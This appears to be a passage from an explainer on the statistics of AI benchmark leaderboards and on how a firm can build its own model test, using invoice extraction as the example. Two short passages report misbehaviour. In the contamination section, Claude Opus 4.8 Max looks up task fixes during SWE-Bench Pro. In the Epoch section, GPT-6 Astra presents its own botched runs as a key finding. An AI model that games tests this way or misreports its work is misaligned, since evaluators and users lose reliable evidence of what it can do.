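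### Many comparisons at once

A ranking of ten models implies 45 comparisons between pairs. A significance test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference between two equally good models. If all ten models were equally good and the benchmark was large, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of the 45 pairs would appear to differ significantly.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, to count as significant. In the sign test, a model that lost no discordant tasks would then need to win at least 11, compared with six for a single comparison. On 40 invoices, 11 wins and no losses would be a lead of 27.5 points.

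*Holm's method* gives the same protection against any false alarm but finds more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/45, the second with 0.05/44 and so on, and counts differences as significant until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The more lenient *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share among the reported differences below a limit, usually 5%. The tester finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than 0.05 times its position divided by 45, and counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant.

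The correction should cover every comparison that someone made or that readers are likely to make from the ranking, not just those reported. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs among nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Three of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking still didn't differ significantly, including one pair whose models were 1.3 points apart.

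A much smaller benchmark can separate models better if their scores are further apart. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) also compared nine models, on about 160 accounting tasks, and found significant differences in 34 of the 36 pairs after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The two exceptions were neighbours in the ranking, with gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points. Three other pairs of neighbours were only narrowly significant, but all models two or more places apart differed clearly. The benchmark scores answers by how many criteria they meet, which gives more information per task than pass or fail.

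### Intervals for ranks

A confidence interval for a score doesn't directly show which places in the ranking a model could hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe a way to calculate this from the pairwise tests. For each model, count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, after Holm's correction. If *M* models are in the ranking and first place is the best, the interval runs from

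$$1+\text{(number significantly better)}\quad\text{to}\quad M-\text{(number significantly worse)}$$

If a model on a leaderboard of ten is significantly worse than two of the others and significantly better than four, its true rank is anywhere from third to sixth.

When applied to Chatbot Arena votes on 45 models, the method put Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly first, with an interval that included no other place. The second-place model could have been anywhere from second to seventh, and the seventh-place model anywhere from second to eighth. A reader could trust the first place but not the order of the next seven models.

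The same researchers also tested 15 models on individual MMLU subjects. In high-school macroeconomics, the models fell into distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the intervals overlapped almost completely, so the ranking contained no usable information.

Resampling the tasks many times and reporting the range of ranks each model usually gets works badly when models are equally good. In simulations with ties, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues drew fewer tasks than the benchmark contains because ties cause this kind of failure.

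A 95% confidence interval usually applies to each model separately. Someone who picks a model after looking at the whole ranking needs wider intervals, which have a 95% probability of all being correct at once.

Rank intervals, like score intervals, depend on what the tasks are supposed to represent. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) analyzes 15 models' answers to 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, with each question worded 100 ways. When it treats all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, every model has its own rank. When it treats the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals widen and any of three models could be fourth. A buyer whose work is unlike any of the 57 subjects should use the wider intervals.

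### Neighbours on real leaderboards

MÖVE is a benchmark for the German public sector, developed at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company. It tests how well models summarise, answer questions and extract topics from documents. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 models on each type of task and counts how many of the 38 pairs of adjacent models have confidence intervals that don't overlap.

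| Task type | Neighbouring pairs told apart | Models in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Question answering | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 1 of 38 | 7 |

(The top group consists of the leader and every model whose interval overlaps the leader's.)

These results arise largely because the models' scores are close together. In topic extraction, the scores run from 0.33 to 0.67, so neighbours are on average about 0.009 apart, while a typical interval is 0.037 wide. Models five or more places apart would usually be distinguishable if the scores were evenly spaced.

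Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is also a strict criterion. If the scores are independent and equally precise, the intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 3.92 standard errors of a single score, but an ordinary test needs a gap of only 2.77. A paired comparison would probably need less. A better test could therefore tell apart more neighbouring models than MÖVE's figures show, although it would need a correction for making 38 comparisons.

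The size of the top group depends on how the benchmark combines its datasets. Dalerci and colleagues weight every dataset equally so that their small collections of German administrative texts count as much as the larger public ones. Weighting by size would shrink the top group from 16 models to 4 in question answering and from 7 to 1 in topic extraction, but the rankings would then mostly reflect the public datasets. The researchers advise readers to treat the rankings for these two task types as tiers and to choose within the top tier by other criteria, such as energy use.

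A 2026 reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results covered 26 agents and found no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs of agents adjacent in the ranking. The agents from 5th to 13th place all scored between 62% and 67%. The reanalysis compared all 325 possible pairs by repeatedly resampling the benchmark's 89 tasks, keeping all runs of a task together, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to account for the number of comparisons.

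Treating all 52,104 runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. The agents were fairly consistent from run to run, so the main difficulty in telling them apart was the small number of tasks.

The reanalysis also compared results for the same model in different harnesses. The highest and lowest scores differed by 22 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (two scores), 15 for Claude Opus 4.5 (four scores), 8 for Claude Opus 4.6, 6 for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. These differences are much larger than most gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard, and the reanalysis concludes that buyers should put their effort into choosing a harness.

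That claim goes further than the evidence. The range between the best and worst of four scores is naturally larger than the gap between two neighbours in a sorted list, and luck widens that range. Judging whether the model or the harness matters more would also require comparing different models within one harness, which the data didn't allow.

Scores are even more crowded on a board with hundreds of models. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks with a total of 28,659 questions. Only three of the 394 leads were statistically significant by an ordinary test, before any correction for hidden versions. The typical lead was about one-sixth of its standard error.

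### When a test finds no difference

The Terminal-Bench reanalysis calls the pairs it couldn't separate "statistically equivalent", but a test can miss a real difference, and the firm's test may have missed one between A and B.

To show that two models are practically equal, a buyer first has to decide the largest difference that would not matter. Neuhof and Benjamini call this an *indifference margin* and use 2 points as an example. The models count as equal if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin. If A and B disagreed on 10% of invoices and scored exactly the same, the firm would need about 960 invoices to show that the true gap is less than 2 points.

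A margin is also useful on very large tests, where a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. A buyer can then ask whether one model leads by more than 2 points, not just whether it leads at all.

An entry just below the edge of a tier may be as good as one just above it. A test may fail to separate the first model from the second, or the second from the third, but still separate the first from the third. Where a tier ends therefore depends on the rule used to draw the tiers and on the confidence level. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier with 80% rank intervals, 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals.

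### A benchmark with one project

Some leaderboards are too small for any of these calculations. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark*, a July 2026 post, describes a programmer's own tests, in which every model builds the same small chat application with the web framework Ruby on Rails. The programmer marks each application out of 100 for qualities such as completeness, error handling and the usefulness of its automated tests.

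Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 97, ahead of the newer Opus 4.8 with 95 and Fable 5 with 94. The differences came from a few design decisions. Opus 4.8, for example, lost points because it didn't limit the length of the stored conversation or check for a missing access key. The author treats all scores above 90 as one group and warns that their order wouldn't predict which model would do better on another job.

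When Fable 5 built the application a second time, it scored 93 instead of 94, although the two projects had different faults. One repeat is too little to measure how much scores vary between runs. The marking was less stable. The author first gave GPT 5.5's project 96, but later compared it with a newer model's project, found faults that the first review had missed, and lowered its score to 85. The 11-point correction is larger than the range of the top group, and it moved GPT 5.5 from near the top of the table to below the author's line at 90.

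The line is therefore a practical judgment rather than a statistical result, but it is still more sensible than reading meaning into each place. AkitaOnRails uses the table mainly to discard models whose projects had a broken core or needed major rework, then chooses among the strong ones by cost, speed and personal experience. A single project is better evidence for discarding a model than for ranking it precisely, because a model that calls functions that don't exist has shown a serious weakness, even if another run might have gone better.

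### What the order does show

A large gap in rank usually reflects a real difference. The reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 separated about 250 of its 325 pairs of agents. Nearly a third of the pairs it couldn't separate were neighbours on the leaderboard, and it separated about 83% of the 300 pairs that weren't neighbours. Even a benchmark of 89 tasks can therefore distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but its ranking is weak evidence of which agent is second and which is third.

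Sometimes the order also identifies a clear winner. Mistral Large 3 was alone in the top group for summaries in MÖVE, and one model was alone in the top tier of Tau2 Telecom, which has only 114 tasks. Both leads were large compared with their uncertainty, which a rank doesn't show.

A buyer with only a table of percentages can estimate roughly where the top group ends. For two models that score about 65% on 66 tasks with one run each, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points, so a gap of 12 points would be significant in a single comparison chosen in advance. If the buyer picks the leader from ten models after seeing the scores, the gap has to be about 3.2 standard errors, or 19 points, to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. Repeated runs reduce these figures somewhat.

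Few models in the upper half of a typical leaderboard are 19 points behind the leader. A firm needs a gap that large to claim that one model is better, but it can be less strict if it only wants a shortlist. It could leave out models that are 12 or more points behind and accept a small risk of excluding a good one. Among those that remain, it has no good reason to prefer the first to the fifth, especially if the fifth costs half as much.

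## Why might the leader on a public benchmark not be best for one's own work?

A model can lead a benchmark by far more than luck would explain and still be the wrong choice for a particular firm. Adding tasks reduces the random error in a score, but it doesn't reduce *bias*, an error that pushes the result in the same direction however long the test is. If *b* is the bias in the measured gap between two models and *SE* is the standard error of that gap, the average squared error is

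$$SE^2 + b^2$$

and only the first term shrinks as the test grows.

Suppose that B would score 2 points higher than A on the firm's invoices, but a public benchmark shifts the gap 5 points in A's favour. A's true lead on the benchmark is then 3 points. With 66 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points, and A would score higher about 69% of the time. With 1,000 tasks of the same kind, A would score higher 97% of the time, so a firm that relied on the larger benchmark would be more likely to buy the wrong model.

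### The computers that run the test

On a benchmark like Terminal-Bench, a model works inside a *container*, a closed-off part of a server with its own share of memory and processing power. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks. The strictest setting allowed each task exactly the resources the benchmark recommends and shut the container down as soon as it used more. The loosest had no limit. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

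When Anthropic raised the resource limit to three times the recommended level, the share of tasks that failed because of server errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The pass rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut server errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the pass rate by almost 4 points. The extra resources let the model use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

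A benchmark's memory limit can change the order of two models as well as their scores. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing several large data-science packages, and the container runs out of memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory. A buyer whose servers have plenty of memory has no reason to penalise the first approach.

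If two models run under the same settings, much of the 6-point effect cancels out. A comparison is more likely to mislead when the scores come from different servers, such as a company's own result for its new model and a rival's result from the public leaderboard. Anthropic began its study because its scores didn't match the leaderboard's. It had been enforcing the limits strictly, while the leaderboard's servers let a task exceed them briefly.

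The 6 points are also the difference between two extremes, and more moderate settings differed by just under 2 points. Five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, probably because those problems need less memory. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

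Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the settings are documented and match. That is too lenient for a small benchmark. Anthropic assumes an ordinary sampling margin of 1 to 2 points, but for 89 tasks run once each, at a pass rate of 65%, the 95% margin is about 10 points, even before adding the effect of the servers. Newer versions of Terminal-Bench should be less affected by the servers, because Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic study, later devised the method of setting resource limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

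Faults in the test environment can also lower scores. In May 2026, the developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired 28 of its tasks, nearly a third of the total. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that several tasks no model had solved then became solvable. The largest gains came on tasks with mismatched resources, instructions that didn't fit the tests, or outside software that had since changed.

Sometimes a tester can't run every task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the environments. A model that passed 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it passed.

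The harness can affect a score more than the server does, as the 22-point difference for one model in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 reanalysis suggests. A score is easiest to interpret when the tester reports both the harness and the server.

### Marking errors

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified and also marks solutions by running tests. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, audited both benchmarks in 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten combinations of model and settings attempt each task three times, for 900 runs per benchmark. An AI model then judged whether each solution really solved the problem.

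| | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Many tests come from the original project and depend on the solution looking like the original programmer's. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests import a function by a name that never appears in the instructions. A model that puts the same logic somewhere else fails, even though its program behaves correctly.

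If a model truly solves a share *c* of the tasks, error rates like SWE-Bench Pro's would give it an average score of

$$0.76c + 0.085(1-c) = 0.085 + 0.675c$$

A model that solves 80% would score 62.5%, and one that solves 70% would score about 55.8%. The models would still rank in the right order, but the gap would shrink from 10 points to less than 7. Without pairing, detecting the smaller gap would take about 830 tasks per model instead of 290.

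Marking errors bias a comparison when they affect some models more than others. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the tasks, but the tests reject 24% of the first model's correct solutions and only 15% of the second's, because the second writes code more like the original programmers'. The first would score 49% and the second 54.4%, and adding more tasks would not close the gap.

The audit's exact rates are uncertain because the 900 runs come from only 30 tasks, and a faulty test tends to affect every run of its task. In the extreme case, where the tests for seven of the 30 tasks reject every correct solution and the rest reject none, the Wilson interval for the share of such tasks would run from 12% to 41%. The model judge can also be wrong, and Datacurve benefits if buyers distrust SWE-Bench Pro.

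Other evidence supports the criticism, though. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a separate audit and estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The program has to check whether a number is *not* in a list. The number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the answer should be "true", but the test requires "false". The benchmark copied tests written before the project corrected this mistake.

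The near-perfect figures for DeepSWE deserve more doubt. According to Epoch AI, its tasks have hand-written marking programs that check what the software does rather than how it is written. But *Auditing DeepSWE*, a critical reply, found a reference solution that fails its own test, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

Careful review reduces such faults but does not remove them all. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 problems, with three independent reviews of each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Some tests were still too narrow and rejected valid solutions, while others checked for features that the instructions never mentioned. Faults are probably more common among these 138 than in the whole set, because OpenAI picked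 problems that were hard for a strong model.

### Work that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Even perfect tests may accept work that the people who have to use it would reject. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of this problem on SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, and said whether they would accept each one. Most of these changes had passed the automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

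Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept.

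Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. These weaknesses varied by model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked almost equal on the automated tests, with 61 and 63 passing changes for the maintainers to review, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. Claude Opus 4 passed more automated tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because most of the extra passes had poor code quality.

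Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments from a reviewer and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. It tested only one harness, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use, but METR's request that they ignore missing tests favoured the models.

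METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution for only one task. That is 3.7% of tasks (Wilson interval 0.7% to 18%), so false rejections are probably less common here than the 24% Datacurve reported for SWE-Bench Pro.

This gap between passing a test and being useful matters more for some work than for others. There is hardly any gap in the firm's invoice test, because the firm wants exactly a record that matches the checked one in every field. A firm that wants readable reports or maintainable software has to judge qualities that automated tests often miss.

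### Leaked answers

Public tasks and their solutions often spread online. A model may have seen them in training or find them during the test. Either kind of *contamination* can raise its score without making it better at new work.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, measured the second kind on SWE-Bench Pro. It built an AI agent to read the records of test runs. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max passed, the agent judged that the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then hid the projects' change history and restricted internet access.

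| | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

A model may look up an answer it could have found alone. Opus passed about 55% of all the tasks by retrieving the fix, but its score fell by only 14 points when access was restricted. If the restriction affected no other passes, Opus still solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up.

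The gap between the two models grew from 12.4 points to 19, so contamination can hide a real difference as well as create a false one. Cursor has an interest in how its model compares with others, but its model's score fell more. Part of the drop may also come from losing access to ordinary documentation, which limits on internet access can block along with leaked solutions.

One defence is to use new tasks. Datacurve commissions the tasks for DeepSWE rather than taking them from published changes, according to AI Engineer (2026), and models attempt them without internet access. *Auditing DeepSWE* checked the originality of one of the 113 tasks and found no published solution. This is consistent with Datacurve's claim, but one task is far too few to establish it for all of them. The firm's invoices have an advantage here because neither they nor the correct records have ever been public.

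### Tasks that resemble someone else's work

A benchmark with accurate marking and no leaks can still test the wrong things for a particular buyer. Epoch AI compared its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, with how well models do the work of its staff.

In the first round, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would get, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt per task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of the requirements for a human employee that the model's work met.

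Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead on the index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% doesn't mean a model could take over 65% of the work, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those results had a person submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

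*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests, run in November on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but on Epoch AI's tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Someone choosing by the index would have had no reason to prefer either model, even though Claude Fable 5.2 did much better work for this employer. None of the six models met the employee standard.

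The 17-point gap is uncertain because tests of this kind are small. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the gap would be about 7.5 points and the 95% interval would run from roughly 0 to 34. The study is stronger evidence that the index can miss differences that matter to an employer than it is for a gap of exactly 17 points.

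Another test of professional work ranks the same two models in the opposite order. GDPx, a benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but did badly at software engineering. If the tasks are evenly spread, each field has only about 19, so the overall order is more reliable than the results for any one field.

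Similar reversals appear inside Epoch AI's index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 when it was first tested. It also set a record in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall ranking would have misled a firm that wanted a programming assistant.

The leading models can differ even among the benchmarks of one publisher. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page also shows the top three models on several other tests:

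| Type of work | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing decisions | GPT-6.1 Sol, 19.6% | Grok 4.6, 16.4% | Grok 4.7, 12.1% |
| Workplace documents | Grok 4.6, 17.1% | Fable 5.1, 15.8% | Grok 4.7, 15.2% |
| Legal work | Grok 4.6, 40.7% | GLM 5.3, 37.8% | Muse Spark 1.3, 36.5% |
| Design of software libraries | Opus 5.5, 48.9% | Fable 5.1, 47.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 45.1% |

The leads are between 1.3 and 3.2 points, so luck could explain some of the changes in first place, but it is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Grok 4.6 is first or second on three of the tests but isn't among the top three for library design, where the leading models come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

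Two benchmarks meant to represent real professional work can also show very different gaps between the same models. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. On Agents' Last Exam, which draws on 55 occupations and marks the work automatically, GPT-5.5 led and Fable 5 was in the same top group, according to the newsletter *AI #172*. Someone buying video editing and someone buying bookkeeping could reasonably weigh these two results very differently.

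### Does equal training remove the disagreement?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that ordinary scores gave contradictory rankings, even on benchmarks meant to test similar skills. The rankings agreed much better when they *fine-tuned* the models before each test, training each one further on the same examples of that benchmark's tasks.

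On this account, benchmarks rank models differently largely because developers' training data may include many tasks like those in one benchmark and few like those in another. Fine-tuning every model on the same examples reduces the resulting advantages, so the remaining differences in scores more closely reflect a general ability that shows up on most benchmarks.

A buyer who will use a model without further training, though, benefits from the head start. If A's developer trained it on millions of invoices and B's didn't, A may be better at invoices from the first day, and the firm has no reason to correct for that. The ranking after fine-tuning instead shows which model would do best if the firm trained all of them on its own records.

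The finding is still a good reason for the firm to include a generally strong model in a trial, though only a weak reason to buy one without testing it. A model that does well on many benchmarks is a sensible candidate even if none of them involves invoices, particularly if the firm has thousands of checked records and might fine-tune a model later. Detailed instructions and worked examples can also prepare a model for a job, but they change it much less than training does.

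### What public scores are good for

Reading a leaderboard is free, whereas a full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 can cost thousands of dollars per model. Public benchmarks also cover far more kinds of work than a single firm could test. The firm may later want its model to answer suppliers' emails or check contracts, and a test on 40 invoices wouldn't measure how well the model would do either.

Public scores are somewhat related to usefulness. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of professional work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to come with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs. Despite the gap it found, METR also says people can use benchmarks to compare models.

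Benchmarks are at their most useful for excluding weak models, because a very large lead is hard to explain by luck and bias together. Suppose that the gap between two models on a public benchmark typically differs from their gap on the firm's own work by 10 points in either direction, quite apart from sampling error. The 10 points are invented, and a firm would have to learn the real figure from experience. If it had no other information about the models, the chance that the benchmark's leader is also better on its own work would be:

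| Lead on the benchmark | Benchmark of 66 tasks | Benchmark of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% | 69% |
| 10 points | 80% | 84% |
| 20 points | 96% | 98% |
| 30 points | over 99% | over 99% |

If one model led by 20 points or more, the firm could drop the lower-scoring one at little risk, even with a benchmark of only 66 tasks. If the lead were 5 points, the firm would have about a one-in-three chance of dropping the better model, and a benchmark 15 times as long would hardly reduce that risk.

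## How does one build a test from one's own work?

Public scores can help the firm cut a long list of models to a short list. To choose from the short list, it needs a better test than the 40 invoices its clerks picked by hand. More invoices would help, but the test can still mislead if the firm chooses them badly, tunes one model more than another or marks the results inconsistently.

### What the test has to decide

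The firm should write down the decision before it collects any invoices, because the decision determines what counts as a pass. If clerks will check every record before payment, the firm wants the model whose records need the fewest corrections. If records will go straight to payment, a wrong amount is much worse than a record that the model leaves blank and flags for a clerk, so the test has to count wrong records and flagged ones separately.

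NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, also starts with the purpose. Its first practice is to define clear objectives, and its second is to pick benchmarks that meet them, according to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 and closed the comment period on 31 March, but the news page of its AI centre listed no final version in early December.

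Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what a buyer needs. It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft was open for comment until October.

Anthropic suggests checking the definition of a pass by asking whether two experts would independently give the same verdict. The firm could have two clerks mark the same 20 records. They might disagree about whether "Mueller" matches "Müller", or whether the amount should include an early-payment discount. The firm should settle such points before the test and include the resulting rules in the models' instructions, so that no model fails for breaking a rule it wasn't given.

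The test should also include documents that shouldn't produce a new record, such as payment reminders and duplicate invoices. Otherwise a model that turns every document into a record could get a perfect score. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude models, it included questions that needed a search and questions that didn't, because a test with only the first kind would favour a model that always searches.

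### Drawing the invoices

People who pick test documents by hand tend to skip illegible ones or choose too many interesting ones. The firm can avoid this by numbering every document from the past year and using a spreadsheet to pick a random sample. A full year includes seasonal work, such as the credit notes that suppliers send in January. Difficult scans should stay in the sample if the model will have to read them in use.

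Anthropic advises developers to start by drawing test tasks from real failures, which is a good way to improve a product but a poor way to choose between models. Suppose the firm already uses model A and builds its test from invoices that A got wrong. Model B would probably look better even if the two were equally good, because the test leaves out invoices that only B would get wrong.

A purely random draw may include very few of the rare invoices that cause the most trouble. The firm can instead divide its invoices into types, draw at random within each type, and take more of the rare types than their share of the work. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. The overall pass rate is then a weighted average:

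$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

*W<sub>h</sub>* is type *h*'s share of the firm's real work, and *p̂<sub>h</sub>* is the model's pass rate on the test invoices of that type. Suppose the firm tests 300 invoices, 100 of each type:

| Type of invoice | Share of the firm's work | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Foreign currency | 15% | 86 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
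| Handwritten | 5% | 78 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Unweighted total | | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| **Weighted total** | | **90.4%** | **94.2%** |

A passes more of the test invoices, but B would pass more of the firm's actual invoices, because most of them are ordinary. A's weighted total is 0.80 × 92% + 0.15 × 86% + 0.05 × 78%, or 90.4%, which is 3.8 points below B's. If the firm expanded abroad and its work shifted to 55% ordinary and 40% foreign invoices, it could change the weights without rerunning the models. B's lead would then fall to 1.8 points.

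The standard error of a weighted pass rate is

$$SE=\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where *n<sub>h</sub>* is the number of test invoices of type *h*. For A it is 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 for 300 invoices drawn at random from the whole year. The firm gives up some precision in the overall rate because only a third of its test covers the type that makes up 80% of its work.

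In return, it learns much more about the rare types. A random draw of 300 would include only about 15 handwritten invoices. Suppose the test has 100 instead, and A alone passes 18 of them while B alone passes 4. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.004, which is good evidence that A reads handwriting better. With 15 invoices, the models would differ on only three or four, too few for a significant result.

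The sign test doesn't work for the weighted totals, because it counts every invoice on which the models disagree equally. The firm can instead score each invoice 1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes and 0 otherwise, then average the scores within each type and weight the averages. The standard error formula is the same, except that the variance of the scores within each type replaces *p̂<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p̂<sub>h</sub>*). If the models disagree on 8 ordinary, 12 foreign and 22 handwritten invoices, the standard error of B's 3.8-point lead is 2.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 8.3 points, so the firm can't yet be confident that B is better overall.

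How many invoices of each type to draw depends on what mistakes cost. If *c<sub>h</sub>* is the cost of a mistake on type *h*, the most precise estimate of the total cost of mistakes comes from making each type's share of the test proportional to

$$W_h\,c_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

With A's pass rates, and if every mistake costs the same, that means a test of about 75% ordinary, 18% foreign and 7% handwritten invoices, close to the actual mix. If a mistake on a foreign invoice cost five times as much as any other, just over half the test should be foreign invoices. The firm has to guess the pass rates beforehand, but a rough guess is enough.

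### One set for tuning and another for choosing

Most firms try a prompt, look at the mistakes, rewrite the prompt and try again. If they do this on the invoices that will decide the purchase, the final score will be too high, for the same reason that the top score on a leaderboard is too high.

Suppose the firm tries 20 prompts for A on the same 40 invoices, and A's true pass rate is 90% with each prompt. If the scores were unrelated, the best score would average 97.7%, as it would for 20 equally good models. Scores from the same model on the same invoices are related, but even if any two had a correlation of 0.5, the best would average about 95%. If the firm tried only one prompt for B, the comparison would favor A by about 5 points, which is as large as the difference the firm is trying to detect.

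The firm therefore needs a *tuning set*, on which people can try as many prompts as they like, and a separate *choosing set*, which they don't use until the prompts are final. The 40 original invoices would make a good tuning set, since everyone has already seen the results. If someone studies the failures in the choosing set and then changes a prompt, those invoices become part of the tuning set, and the firm needs new ones for its final comparison.

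Tuning is also the time to find faults in the setup, such as scans that arrive upside down or answers that the software cuts off. If these faults appear in the choosing set, people will be tempted to excuse the failures of the model they prefer. The firm can prevent this by deciding in advance which failures allow a new run. For example, it might repeat any run that ends in a server error, for either model, and count all other results as they stand.

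### Equal treatment of the candidates

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says testers should always mark every model's outputs in the same way, but may use different prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and its guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

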